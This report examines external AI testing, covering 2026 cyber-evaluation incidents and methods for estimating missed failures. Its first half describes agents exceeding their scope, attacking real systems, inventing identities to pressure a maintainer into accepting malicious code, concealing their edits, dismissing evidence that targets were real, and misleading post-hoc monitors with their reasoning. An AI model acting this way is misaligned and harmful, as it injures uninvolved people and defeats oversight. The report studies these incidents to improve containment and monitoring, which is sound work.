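A test can do damage while it runs, before the developer can repair any flaw it finds. The danger is greatest when testers measure how well an AI agent can carry out cyberattacks. For these tests the developer usually switches off the classifiers that block such attacks in the public product. The classifiers guard against people who misuse the model, but they also stop the model from attacking somebody by mistake, so switching them off removes both protections.

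The tester then has to supply that check. Containment limits what an agent can reach, and monitoring lets staff notice and stop an agent that goes beyond its task. OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's own tests and attacked Hugging Face. Several organisations then discovered, in July 2026, that outside tests had also reached real targets.

### AISI's cyber evaluation of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI ran the challenge 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and ran the models without the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

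Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none. The models seem to differ, but 9 in 43 isn't a dependable failure rate because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort.

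That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

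According to OpenAI (2026), the agents' task was to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of scope. It didn't prohibit deceiving people or explain how the agents could use the internet, which AISI had let them access so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. The mistake can't fully explain why agents overstepped, because they also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

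The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. Three days later, on the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

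AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August. Before publishing its report, it also notified GitHub, the code-sharing platform where much of the activity took place, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted.

### The Irregular incidents

Irregular, a security company, tests unreleased models for several developers, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Its tests had internet access by mistake, whereas the AISI test allowed it deliberately.

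Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest early account of containment failures. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In each case, the prompt said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access.

Four of the six runs involved the same target. Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real domain. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one online, attacked it and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In the sixth run, an internal research model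 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic at first missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems in January. It found the incident in August while gathering transcripts for an investigation by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It had hurried the first search so that it could publish quickly, which was reasonable, but the missed incident shows that early counts can be too low.

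Other developers have disclosed less. OpenAI reported on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test by Irregular, because the site's domain matched the name of a fictional target, and had then found and used credentials for the site. Meta's incident appears to have the same cause. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that a test environment inadvertently gave Meta's models access to real systems, and ComplexDiscovery reports that an Irregular spokesperson traced the incident to the fault Anthropic had disclosed.

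Google's case is less clear. The TechRadar column *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The date alone doesn't show whether an outside tester was involved.

Anthropic and Irregular describe the extent of the fault differently. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Both agree that the internet connection was open when it shouldn't have been, and Irregular may be counting that as the single issue. But the name clash explains only some of the attacks and had nothing to do with the malicious package.

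### Three causes

The incidents combined configuration errors, unclear authorisation and bad behaviour by the models, in different proportions.

| Incident | Configuration error | Unclear authorisation | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber range | Some prompts made the task look unsolvable within its scope | No rules for using the internet | Deceived people to complete the task |
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Internet left on, and a fictional name matched a real domain | No limits on where to search | Recognised that the target was real and continued |
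| Mythos 5 and the software package | Internet left on | No limits on where to search | Dismissed strong evidence that the internet was real |
| Internal research model | Internet left on | No limits on where to search | Misread the evidence at first, then stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than model failures. Irregular likewise said the name clash revealed nothing notable about any particular model. In September, Anthropic changed its view. It said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their situation, and identified two faults in their behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a narrow task.

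Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by restarting the models from points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded much more to authorisation, and went ahead far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had approved the attack. Clear written limits might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but would have been a weaker defence against Mythos 5. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

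Anthropic also built a simulated task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their 30% may overstate how often they would attack a real target. Testers still can't assume that newer models will need less containment, because AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

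Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Configuration is therefore the best place to start, because a sealed network protects outsiders however the model reasons. But isolation can also fail, as it did when the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

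### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Internal evaluations soon resumed, but Reuters reports that external tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that external tests had restarted under new conditions. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these conditions, and said it follows them internally.

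The tester must state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Anthropic wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no internet. If somebody has left a connection open, the claim is false but the instruction still applies. Irregular's models were told something untrue about their network, which gave them a reason to treat every real system they reached as part of the simulation.

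By default, the test must run in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model. The keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take them. The tester must verify the isolation before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes outside its scope.

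Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often try other approaches when the intended one can't work. Before the evaluation begins, they should have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision and without internet access, and instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds.

During the test, a monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model acts outside its scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

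### Why monitoring is difficult

Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had finished. That approach is unlikely to catch rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of them.

Software can check every run, but the agent in a cyber test is supposed to attack something, so much of its legitimate activity looks like an attack. Irregular says existing tools flag most of this legitimate activity. If a monitor caught all six bad runs and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, staff would receive about 1,400 false alarms. Giving the monitor the written scope should help, since it can then look for attacks on the wrong target rather than attacks in general.

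A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a set of monitors that review transcripts after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Network records are a useful second source because they show where the traffic went, regardless of what the model wrote.

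Stopping runs can also distort a test's result. If the monitor mistakenly ends a run that would have succeeded, and the tester counts it as a failure, the model will look less capable than it is. Testers should report stopped runs separately so readers can see how many there were.

### Telling the people affected

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations three days later. It initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. People harmed by a test may therefore depend on the tester to tell them.

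Anthropic's August conditions don't set a deadline for doing this. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on scope, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers, and set up clearer procedures for reporting incidents.

A tester may also discover months later that an old test had a faulty configuration. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers should be able to find out whether their own tests used that configuration. This would require testers to record the configuration of every run. Anthropic's fourth incident, which took place in January and came to light in August, shows why the proposal is sensible.

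### Towards a shared standard

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, the closest thing to a common standard so far. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

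The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit, so AISI's incident would count even though AISI had allowed internet access and hadn't written down how the agents could use it. The agencies also define near-misses as events that could easily have become incidents.

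Much of the advice matches Anthropic's. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, routing any internet traffic through a monitored gateway, and using each test environment only once. They also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the later stages. Operators should preserve evidence and have a shutdown policy that also covers failures of the monitors. Before restarting an agent, they should check that monitoring and shutdown work and get approval from senior leaders.

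The TechRadar column objects that the agencies wrote for AI companies and neglected the organisations that those companies' agents might attack. The objection is partly unfair, because one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and another passage recommends a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary, so an affected company can't insist on prompt notice. The column says that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach.

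Other governments have taken similar steps. Australian guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and using short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards, which fits what Anthropic found about Mythos 5.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and that it could resume most of its work. On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans to develop practices that could later inform formal standards, though AISI isn't seeking to impose requirements.

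Irregular promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations securely, including when to allow internet access. OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular doesn't appear to have published the paper yet.

### Realism, cost and who can still test

Irregular opposes a complete ban on internet access during tests. It argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without access may not show what they could do with the model. An unrealistically low score could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. According to Insurance Journal, AI companies have been debating whether to deliberately connect some cyber tests to the internet, which would reverse a long-standing practice of isolating test software.

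This is a serious argument, but the people most exposed to an online test, such as the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive, haven't agreed to take part. Isolation is therefore the better default, and testers should have to justify each exception. Isolated tests can often keep much of the realism. AISI's agents needed the internet mainly to download tools, and an approved collection of tools could have met most of that need.

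Testers could also build an imitation internet, but if such replicas become common, models will have better grounds for mistaking the real internet for one. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time checking whether its connection was real, and wrongly concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet.

Stricter conditions also require money and time, because a tester needs a hardened sandbox, a working monitor and someone to respond to its alerts. A large firm can spread the costs over many contracts, while a university group may have to build everything for one study. Charnock and colleagues found that short deadlines and limited information already make external evaluations less rigorous. A tester who has five days with a model and spends two checking the sandbox has only three left for the test. Some independent testers would probably give up, and developers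 would hear from a narrower group of outsiders.

Excluding small testers wouldn't necessarily make testing safe, since neither AISI nor Irregular was small or inexperienced. Developers should judge the test environment rather than the reputation of the organisation that runs it. A developer or public institute could also maintain a secure environment to which small testers need bring only their tasks, though the host could see what they were testing.

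Most external testing doesn't need these precautions. Comparing a chatbot's medical advice in two languages, for example, can't lead to a database break-in. Anthropic's conditions apply only to cyber tests with reduced safeguards, which is a sensible limit for now. But agents can do harm in other ways, and the US agencies mention unauthorised payments and control of physical equipment. The agencies have left a system for scoring the severity of incidents to future work, so testers have no common scale for deciding how much containment a test needs.

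## Which kinds of evaluation gain from outside testers

Every additional tester adds security risk, supervision or time spent sorting reports, so it helps a developer to know which tests outsiders improve most. Longpre and colleagues list four advantages of independent testers over a company's own staff and contractors: they are far more numerous, cover more kinds of expertise, have no conflict of interest, and can respond quickly when a new problem appears. Few tests benefit from all four. A thousand volunteers may well find a rare fault in a chatbot, but they can't judge whether a laboratory protocol would work unless some of them are biologists.

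### What numbers add

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations, staff who try 1,000 conversations have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing the failure at least once. In a public preview with 50,000 conversations, the chance is over 99%.

But if users report only one in 20 of the dangerous answers they receive, the developer has about a 22% chance of getting even one report from the preview.

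A test that finds no failures also limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 333, and after 50,000 it is about one in 16,700. A failure rate at that second bound would still mean about 600 failures a day in a product with 10 million daily conversations.

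Both calculations require trials that resemble real use. Suppose 1% of all conversations are in Yoruba, and the chatbot fails in one of every 100 of those but never in other languages. The overall failure rate is still one in 10,000, but 50,000 trials in English would never reveal the problem, and the rule of three would give a bound that is too low. Yoruba speakers would need only 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

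The failure rates red teamers find can't fill this gap, because the testers are trying to cause failures. More broadly, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to be sure a result holds outside the test setting.

Developers can build realistic tests from records of past conversations, which outsiders lack. OpenAI used such records to estimate how often GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 with the model's behaviour in real use. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. They were also better than a set of prompts that had caused trouble before at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common.

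The researchers finalised their main predictions before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after GPT-5.4's release. An AI model graded both the simulated and the real conversations, so the comparison wouldn't reveal kinds of misbehaviour the grader overlooks. For failures a grader can recognise, a developer with good records probably gains little from a crowd of outside testers. Outsiders are more useful when a product has a new feature with no past conversations, or when nobody has yet defined the failure.

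### Estimating what a test has missed

Some failures are too rare to appear even in a large preview. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast them from a small test. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

A model's replies vary, so a request that it usually refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. For each test request, the researchers measure the probability of such an answer, which they call the *elicitation probability*. They then take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and extend the trend to the much larger number of requests a product would receive. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that one request in *n* reaches or exceeds, the trend is

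−log *Q*(*n*) = *C n*^(−*c*),

where *C* and *c* are constants that the researchers fit to the test results.

Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 10⁻³, and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻². The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2, while *n* has grown tenfold. If this trend continues, one request in 10,000 will reach about 5%, and one in 100,000 about 13%. A developer could therefore expect some requests to be quite effective even though none in its test was.

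Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast how effective the most effective of 90,000 would be. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

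The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt. The researchers tested it on Claude models from 2024, with far fewer requests than the billions that popular products receive. The method can reduce the number of trials a developer needs, but the developer still needs a realistic set of requests, which outsiders can help supply.

Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour that somebody has already defined. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen. It builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians also use for undiscovered animal species. If 60 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new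 kind is about 60/1,000, or 6%.

A developer who recalculates this figure after every session and stops when it looks low may stop because of a lucky run. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tried the method on records of people working with coding agents, where it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

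That number depends on how finely the researchers divide failures into categories. They had 538 categories for at most 1,033 failed sessions, so many categories contained only one or two examples. Broader categories would have let them stop sooner. An AI model identified the failures, and the researchers treated its verdicts as correct in their main experiment.

Li and colleagues' method can also adjust for testers whose tasks differ from real use, by giving more weight to sessions on tasks that the testers attempt too rarely. The developer must know how common each task is in testing and in real use. A developer who assigns the tasks already knows the first, but one who opens a preview to volunteers has to estimate both.

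### What variety adds

If outsiders search in the same way as staff, they mostly find the same flaws. The overlap between the two groups' findings can help to estimate how many flaws remain, through *capture–recapture*, a method biologists developed to count animals.

In an invented example, insiders find 40 flaws, outsiders find 50, and 10 flaws appear on both lists. The outsiders found 10 of the insiders' 40, or a quarter. If they also found a quarter of all the flaws, the total is

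40 × 50 / 10 = 200.

The two groups have found 80 different flaws between them, so an estimated 120 remain undiscovered. Because the estimate depends on only 10 shared flaws, chance alone makes it uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 110 to 270 for the total number of flaws.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that outsiders are just as likely to find a flaw that insiders found as one that insiders missed. If some flaws are easy for everyone to find, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. For example, 20 shared flaws would give an estimate of 100 in total. If the groups look in different places, the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high. With only 5 shared flaws, the estimate would be 400. The estimate also rises if staff fail to recognise that two reports describe the same flaw.

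Research on web browsers suggests that independence can fail in both ways at once. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, analysed 25,358 security reports on Chromium, the software behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Insiders and outsiders reported significantly different types of flaw, which would make a capture–recapture estimate too high. In Chromium, insiders most often reported code that reads or writes outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory the program has already released. But people also tended to rediscover flaws soon after the first report. This suggests a limited pool of easy flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

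A developer can reduce both errors by estimating each type of flaw separately, although each estimate then depends on fewer shared flaws. The total is best treated as a rough warning that many flaws may remain.

### Evidence from software and AI

The browser study gives good evidence that outsiders complement a company's staff. More than 90% of the flaws in Chromium's stable releases, the versions most people use, had no second independent finder. Someone else would probably have found some of them if Google had taken longer to fix them, so the figure overstates how hard they were to find.

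But outsiders don't necessarily find the flaws attackers use. Atefi and colleagues identified 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. Among those with a severity rating, 62.5% were critical, compared with 25.8% of the flaws outsiders reported. The comparison is uncertain because there are so few cases, but it suggests that a bounty should reward the kinds of flaw attackers favour.

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. The number of flaws found grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers would find about 2.1 times as many flaws. Each researcher found a limited number in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers complement one another because each brings different skills. They recommend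 putting effort into recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well.

The study can't show that recruiting more people caused the extra discoveries. Software with many flaws may also attract more researchers, who expect to earn more from it. The growth must also slow eventually, since new researchers increasingly report flaws that others have already found. AI failures differ from most software bugs, so the same pattern may not hold for them.

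*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on AI. The study compared 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

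The gap is large, but the comparison favours outsiders. The researchers searched for outside work on each subject and accepted only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. A developer's report covers a whole model and scores 0 on any subject it omits. The scores also measure detail rather than soundness, so a thoroughly described but badly designed test could earn a 3.

Reuel and colleagues' interviews with ten people from model developers help explain the gap. One interviewee said that developers often run these evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation. Another said that companies don't report environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Outsiders have less reason to avoid such subjects, but only the developer can reliably report where its data came from, how much computing it used or how it treated the workers who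 label data and moderate content. Just 8% of the developers' reports mentioned those workers.

### Matching the practice to the form of openness

The table gives the form of openness that seems to suit each practice best.

| Practice | What outsiders mainly add | Suitable form of openness |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory red teaming | Ideas that staff didn't have | Early access for a varied group, then a public preview |
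| Safeguard stress tests | Skill and persistence | Vetted specialists who are exempt from bans, and private bounties |
| Agent security | New attacks on the whole product | Public bounties, and competitions with simulated tasks |
| Languages and local contexts | Knowledge that staff lack | Paid local testers who help to define failures |
| Expert probing | Professional judgement | A few specialists under contract, with enough time |
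| Replication of published claims | Independence | Any researcher, with a stable model version and freedom to publish |

*Exploratory red teaming* looks for problems that nobody has defined. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI finds outsiders especially valuable when a model gains new abilities, tools or ways of interacting with people. There may be no reliable benchmark at that stage, and staff may not know what a good one would measure. The company chooses testers to suit the product. For GPT-4 it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, while for DALL·E 3 it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. A public preview can then reveal problems outside those areas.

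Having many testers matters less here than it used to, because software can generate many of the trials. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that Microsoft's internal red team had too many products to test entirely by hand, so it built an open-source tool, PyRIT, to automate part of the work. Such a tool can try thousands of variations on an idea, but people with unusual knowledge can still suggest ideas that the tool's users wouldn't have had.

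*Safeguard stress tests* need people who will keep attacking a protection after the obvious methods fail. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to defeat GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and most volunteers would have given up sooner. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes manual red teaming as critical for finding new kinds of attack, even though automated methods are increasingly common. The paper also examines when the success rate of attacks is a valid measure of a system's safety. For example, a 3% success rate indicates a much weaker safeguard if the attackers were bored volunteers than if they were well-paid specialists. Outside testers are therefore more useful for finding attacks than for measuring how often attacks succeed.

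*Agent security* suits much wider participation because testers can try to hijack an agent using their own accounts and made-up data, and a program can check whether the agent took the forbidden action.

A permanent bounty needs regular renewal. Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries in the programmes they studied fell to about a third of their first-week level by week 16. They suggest drawing attention to major updates and temporarily raising rewards. A developer could do this whenever it gives an agent a new tool. Tests of an agent's ability to attack other systems are a separate matter because they need strict containment.

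Evaluations of *languages and local contexts* gain most from a variety of testers. A few hundred conversations with the right speakers can reveal more than 50,000 in English, as the Yoruba example shows. Local testers should also help decide what counts as a failure. A developer told Reuel and colleagues that sensitive content is easier to define and measure for a particular cultural background. Developers shouldn't rely on volunteers for this work, because outside evaluators mostly study popular models, and the same interviews suggest that some regions have fewer resources for evaluation.

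In *expert probing*, a few qualified people can be more useful than a large crowd. OpenAI had scientists examine how well its o1 models could design biological experiments and how they handled laboratory safety. Ahmad and colleagues expect expert probing to become harder as models improve, because fewer people will know enough to judge the answers. They also warn that experts with early access may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Choosing experts from several institutions would spread that advantage but not remove it.

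Experts also need time. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four, according to NPR. The AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations says at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its assessment. More experts would have helped only with work they could do in parallel, not with experiments that depend on earlier results.

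*Replication of published claims* depends most on independence. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of a set of harmful requests. A researcher sends the model 500 comparable requests and gets 20 harmful answers, when the claim implies about 5. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but a changed system prompt, a newer model version or stricter grading might, so the developer needs to publish its settings and keep the tested version available. The replication would not be independent if a contract required the developer's approval before the researcher could publish.

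### How OpenAI turns findings into automated tests

Outside tests are expensive to repeat, so OpenAI uses some of their findings to build automated tests for later versions of its systems, as Ahmad and colleagues describe.

OpenAI usually asks testers to record the prompt, the model's output, the kind of problem, a risk rating and any notes that explain the rating. It may also give them a special interface that shows several outputs side by side. Testers who use the ordinary product get closer to what users experience, but their results are harder to turn into a consistent dataset.

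After staff check the testers' examples against OpenAI's policies, OpenAI uses the testers' prompts to generate a larger set. For DALL·E 3, testers found gaps involving misleading images, sexually explicit images and images of self-harm. OpenAI chose some of these areas and had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the testers'. A GPT-4-based classifier then checked whether the language model that handles requests before they reach DALL·E 3 refused or adequately rewrote each forbidden one.

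Red teamers' findings sometimes lead to a different kind of test. Red teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as a string of ordinary characters. OpenAI then tested whether the model could encrypt or compress a message that another model could read. In the tests of GPT-4o's speech feature, the testers' varied voices and accents helped OpenAI check how well the model worked for different speakers.

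This is an efficient use of scarce testers, but a large automated test can look more thorough than it is. If OpenAI turned 20 prompts into 10,000 variations and the model passed them all, the rule of three would suggest a failure rate below 0.03%, but only for requests like those 20, because the variations aren't independent samples of what users might ask. The classifier may also miss the same problems as GPT-4, so staff should check some of its results by hand.

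Ahmad and colleagues explain the method, but they give less evidence of its benefit because they don't report how much failure rates fell after OpenAI introduced these tests. Even with the tests, OpenAI would still need outside testers to find new problems.

### Where openness does harm or cannot reach

A *secret test set* is useful only while its questions stay secret. If they leak into a model's training data, the model can score well by memorising the answers. Suppose a model would get 60% on a 500-question test it had never seen, but it has memorised the answers to 50 of the questions. Its score rises to about 64% without any improvement in ability. A public crowd shouldn't see such questions, but an outside organisation can write and keep them. The developer could still record the questions when the organisation sends them to the developer's model, so the agreement should forbid the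 developer from storing them or training on them.

*Dangerous-capability tests* also become riskier as more people take part. If each tester independently has a 1% chance of leaking a dangerous result, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five testers and 87% with 200. A small, vetted group is safer but offers less variety. The developer can recover some of that variety by inviting a wider group to propose tasks without showing them the model's answers.

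Public testers cannot observe *behaviour during training or internal use*, however many of them there are. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives this limit as one reason for having embedded evaluators. Public testers can still study the released model for signs of what went wrong in training.

*Models that recognise a test* weaken the case for running many trials. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them, only about 100 of 1,000 clean trials show how it would otherwise behave. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. In practice nobody knows how many tests a model has recognised, so this correction can't be precise.

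Evaluators told NPR that they worry about this, and the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching them. Mallen is more optimistic on one question, since he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

Outsiders can help if they make tests more realistic, for example by contributing tasks from their own work, but many more copies of a test that a model can identify as one would add very little. A model is also less likely to identify ordinary use of a public preview as a test, because the users aren't testing it.
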